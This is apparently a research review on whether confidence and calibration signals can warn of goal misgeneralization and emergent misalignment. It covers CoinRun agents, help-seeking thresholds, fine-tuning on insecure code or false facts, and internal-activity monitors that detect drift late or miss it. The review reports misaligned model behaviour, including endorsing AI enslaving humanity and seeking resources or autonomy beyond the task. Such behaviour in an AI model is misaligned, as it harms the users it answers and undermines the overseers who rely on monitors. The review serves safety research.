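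Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually provide another kind of confidence, the probability that their policy (the rule that turns a situation into an action) assigns to each possible action. Training raises the probability of actions that led to reward, so a probability of 0.99 for "jump right" means that training strongly favored jumping right in similar situations. It isn't an estimate of whether people would approve of the action. An evaluator could ask people to mark each action as acceptable or not and calculate an ECE from their answers, but reliable answers would already identify the harmful actions.

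Language models can also be certain while reasoning toward a harmful answer. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) examines where reasoning models correct themselves on safety. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, averaged 1.30 just before these corrections and 1.47 elsewhere. The paper interprets low entropy as commitment to a line of reasoning, whether safe or unsafe.

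Confidence might still help reveal a wrong goal indirectly. Such a goal can go unnoticed until conditions change, and the same change might make the agent less sure of what to do. Researchers have tested this idea in a video game.

### When the coin moves

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail under distribution shift. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly, for instance by getting stuck or running into an enemy. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The paper describes goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

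Their formal definition compares two explanations of what the agent did, its trajectory $\tau$. One is that it was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following an arbitrary program with no goal. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

meaning that the goal explains the behavior better. The agent's confidence appears nowhere in this definition.

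The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Only the coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

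Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced this result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agent also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agent improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and the agent in the later study learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent pursued the coin correctly after it kept learning on the new levels without reward information.

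These remedies require developers to anticipate the change or to let the agent keep learning after it. A warning based on confidence would be useful if it required neither.

### Help that comes too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such a warning. They trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. On the new levels, the first agent played until its uncertainty crossed a threshold, and then the expert chose the next action. They ran each version of the experiment on 1,000 levels.

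They measured uncertainty in five ways:

- the highest probability the policy gave to any action
- the highest raw score before conversion to probabilities
- the probability of the action the agent actually took
- the raw score of that action
- the entropy of all the action probabilities.

The thresholds were percentiles of the agent's highest probabilities on the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked for help whenever its highest probability was lower than 80% of those values.

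With each of the five measures, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But Trinh and colleagues looked at the runs and found that the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the actual difference from training.

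The agent had never had to choose an action at the wall during training, because levels ended as soon as it touched the coin beside the wall. Its uncertainty there was reasonable, but it came after the mistake.

An operator who watched average confidence might have noticed nothing. Trinh and colleagues report that when they set the threshold at a given percentile of the confidence values from training, the agent requested help on very nearly that percentage of steps in the new levels. The distribution of confidence must therefore have been almost the same on both sets of levels, although the expert's help changed some of the situations the agent met.

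When the agent asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, it reached the coin significantly more often than with any of the five measures at the same overall rate of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests were more useful because more of them came early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes five steps near the coin and has a 20% chance of asking at each one. The chance that the expert chooses at least one of those five actions is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, while an agent that saves its requests for the wall gets no help near the coin.

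Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a tight boundary around familiar inputs and flags whatever falls outside it. With the raw image as input, it barely beat the five confidence measures, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. With the agent's internal activity as input, it did about as well as making requests at random. Its requests occurred throughout the level and showed no relation to when the coin appeared.

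### Was the coin missing from the agent's internal state?

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the new levels themselves to find out how much better a helper could be. Most operators can't do this because they can't train on conditions they haven't met yet. At each step, the helper decided whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. Both helpers did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

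The helper that received the game image asked for the expert's action in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other helper, which received only the first agent's internal activity, asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. Coins were often on ledges in these levels, so asking there was a good strategy for a helper with no information about the coin.

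Trinh and colleagues conclude from this that the first agent's internal state did not represent the coin. Training rewards an agent for what it does, and going right was enough, so the agent did not need to track the coin separately. If they are correct, no method that depends on the agent's confidence could have given a warning at the coin, because the agent's calculations were the same with or without it.

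The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The helper's input came only from the agent's second-to-last layer, and information about the coin might have been present earlier in the network. The helper might also have relied on ledges because they were easier to use than a weak signal from the coin. A direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer's activity.

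No independent replication of the help-seeking experiment appears to have been published. The nearest follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same group. It compared 23 methods for choosing when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, arcade games and robot manipulation. Its CoinRun levels varied in difficulty but not in coin position, so they mainly tested limits of ability rather than wrong goals.

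Random asking, with its frequency tuned beforehand, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. That count somewhat understates how well confidence scores did, because five similar ones were ranked against each other. As a group, they significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers directly on the new conditions, varying the helpers' inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's internal activity or action probabilities. The researchers take this as a sign that an agent trained only to do a task alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is both useful and easy to extract. This result supports the explanation for CoinRun, though the agent's goal was mostly right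 in these settings.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

Language models can also carry behavior from training into contexts where it is inappropriate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their original context, so a developer who checked each one would have found nothing wrong. On related questions about gender equality, where the same behavior was inappropriate, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model.

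Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humanity. Other researchers have since produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

Token probabilities do change when fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The models gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. The paper compares the probabilities each model assigns to a fixed harmful answer and a harmless answer to the same question. For each model, fine-tuning made the harmful answer more likely relative to the harmless one in at least 49 of 50 pairs. So a model can become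 more confident in harmful answers, but an operator can only see this by testing specific harmful answers, which a calibration test on factual questions wouldn't include.

### Can disbelief in the training data predict misalignment?

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an early warning based on a model's confidence. The researchers suspected that training a model to give answers it "believes" to be false could make it misaligned, even if the answers were harmless. A model "believes" one answer over another if it gives that answer a higher probability, or if a classifier applied to its internal activity rates that answer as more true.

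They took questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and had a model write wrong answers and then make them more and more wrong. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was "Madrid", and an extremely wrong one said the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level, and tested the resulting models on unrelated questions about values and behavior.

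In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, models became more misaligned when the original model had assigned lower probability to the training answers. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

One advantage of this warning is that a developer can measure the original model's disbelief before fine-tuning begins, so the lead time is the whole training run. The data contained no obviously harmful material to alert anyone.

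But the correlation within each subject is based on only five levels of wrongness. With five points, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or stronger about one time in ten, though less often in four subjects at once. Disbelief and wrongness also rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

Another experiment came closer to how developers update models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues picked 12 facts that the model clearly knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and trained it to state the opposite. They then used a classifier to score how true the model's internal activity made each statement look, and calculated

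$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements}}.$$

All the models stated the false fact when asked. Models that retained more belief in the true fact were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. The 0.96 correlation apparently excludes Pluto, the only fact that clearly broke the pattern.

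Belief that survives training is a much stronger signal than the original disbelief, but a developer can measure it only once training is over, when it would be simpler to test the model for misalignment directly.

The same experiment also shows a limit of measuring disbelief beforehand. For each false fact, the training answers were generated in two versions. The instructions for the first told the model to assert the fact and never admit it was false, while the instructions for the second described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. The original model's belief in each fact was the same for both versions, so measuring it couldn't have shown which version was worse.

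Other ways of screening the data did no better. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%. The same two methods flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

A monitor based on disbelief could also raise false alarms when the world changes, because it would flag true updates that contradict what the model learned earlier. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only false claims about facts the model had already learned, so they couldn't measure how often true updates cause misalignment.

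They also found a rise in what they call overconfidence, a persona vector, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers associate with a character trait. The overconfidence, dishonesty and machiavellianism vectors shifted most after training on wrong answers. But overconfidence here means a style of answering. They didn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the overconfidence gap grew.

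An evaluator who measured ECE with multiple-choice questions, as many studies do, might have missed the change. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in free text, but in multiple-choice questions on the same subject they still gave the right option the highest probability. Their scores on a general exam also hardly fell.

### What changes first during fine-tuning?

To give an early warning during training, a signal would have to change before behavior does. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide some of the best evidence on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, saved copies along the way, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code for the same number of steps. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in each of two runs.

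Where misalignment appeared, it usually did so after models had learned most of the coding task. On average, they had learned 93% of it by the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically significant. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% by step 8 of 40 and showed significant misalignment only afterwards. Developers could often have stopped training before misalignment appeared and kept most of the benefit. But with bad medical advice, misalignment appeared in every model after an average of 39% of training progress, so stopping before then would have lost much of the task.

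The first checkpoint at which misalignment is statistically significant may not be when it began. It may have grown gradually from the start and become large enough to detect only later.

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked task performance, training loss, alignment, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They don't report confidence or calibration, but their TruthfulQA results allow a related test of whether models become less truthful before they become misaligned. Both changes occurred in five runs on insecure code. For each change, the table shows the last checkpoint at which their statistical test did not detect it.

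| Run | Last step without significant misalignment | Last step without a significant loss of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | 36 | 3 |

Truthfulness failed later than alignment in three runs, at about the same time in one and much earlier in one. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behavior closer to the training task degrades first and that truthfulness is closer to writing insecure code than general alignment is. These five runs don't support that order. The results also suggest that a rise in factual errors wouldn't have been a reliable early warning, with or without confidence scores.

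Monitors of internal activity don't clearly provide an early warning either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model's internal activity moves along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on types of training data it hadn't seen before. But it detected a significant shift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned. It is therefore useful for stopping training automatically, but gives little or no lead time.

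### A shift that reasoning keeps out of the answers

An internal signal could still be valuable if the model's answers look normal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found such a case. Disposition drift is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. (The calibration in the title refers to checking a measuring instrument, not to confidence.)

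Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The model can reason in writing before it answers or answer directly. Kaplan asked it 30 questions about self-interest, each worded in six ways, to see whether it would turn down resources or autonomy that its task didn't require. He also measured the seven traits from the monitor described above, including one called "confidence".

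The table shows how much less often the models gave the aligned answer than a model trained only on correct advice. The last two columns show the drop without reasoning and the confidence reading, each as a share of its value when all the training data was harmful.

| Harmful share of training data | Drop with reasoning | Drop without reasoning | Drop without reasoning, share of full | Internal "confidence" shift, share of full |
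|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 11% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 35% | 35% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% | 58% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 84% | 93% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% | 100% |

When three-quarters of the data was harmful, the model looked normal if it reasoned first, but gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often if it answered directly. A few sentences of reasoning removed most of this difference. The model didn't seem to be hiding anything, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

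The internal confidence reading would have revealed a change that a normal test missed. But it moved roughly in step with the model's behavior when answering without reasoning, not ahead of it, and two training runs on the same data could differ by 22% of the full shift. Each row is a separate fine-tuned model, so the table compares different amounts of harmful data rather than following one model over time.

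The internal readings also respond to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice caused about twice as large a shift in the power-seeking reading as the additional shift from harmful answers, although the correct advice didn't make the model less aligned on self-interest. To interpret the reading, an operator would need to compare it with that of a matched model trained on harmless data. Asking the same questions with reasoning turned off is simpler and requires no access to the model's internal activity.

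### The measurement that nobody has published

No published study appears to have measured a language model's calibration error before and after emergent misalignment, though some research has come close. Kaplan's preliminary run included a set of questions called "calibration and disclosure", but it had only about 25 prompts and tested whether the model admitted its limits and whether it invented references. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior before and after fine-tuning. It also tracks capability, coherence and refusals, but not calibration.

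Existing results don't show whether calibration is worse in misaligned models. In the tests by Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-4o was 63.5% accurate on TruthfulQA after training on insecure code, compared with 83.0% after training on secure code. If both versions were equally confident on average, the overconfidence gap was 19.5 points wider in the misaligned one, but there is no record of their confidence to check this.

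A test would need a control model trained on harmless data, because ordinary post-training can damage calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that it raised one model's ECE from 0.017 to 0.264. The test would also need questions outside the training subject, because a model trained to give wrong trivia answers will probably become overconfident about trivia whether or not it becomes misaligned. Training on insecure code teaches no false trivia, so it might leave calibration on trivia unchanged.

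This would take modest effort, since researchers already save checkpoints during fine-tuning and factual benchmarks come with answers. By the earlier calculation, about 340 questions are enough to detect a 5-point change in the overconfidence gap against a known baseline. Comparing two models takes roughly twice as many questions for each, so eight checkpoints would require about 5,400 answers per model, compared with the more than one million that Schreiber and Goldstein collected.
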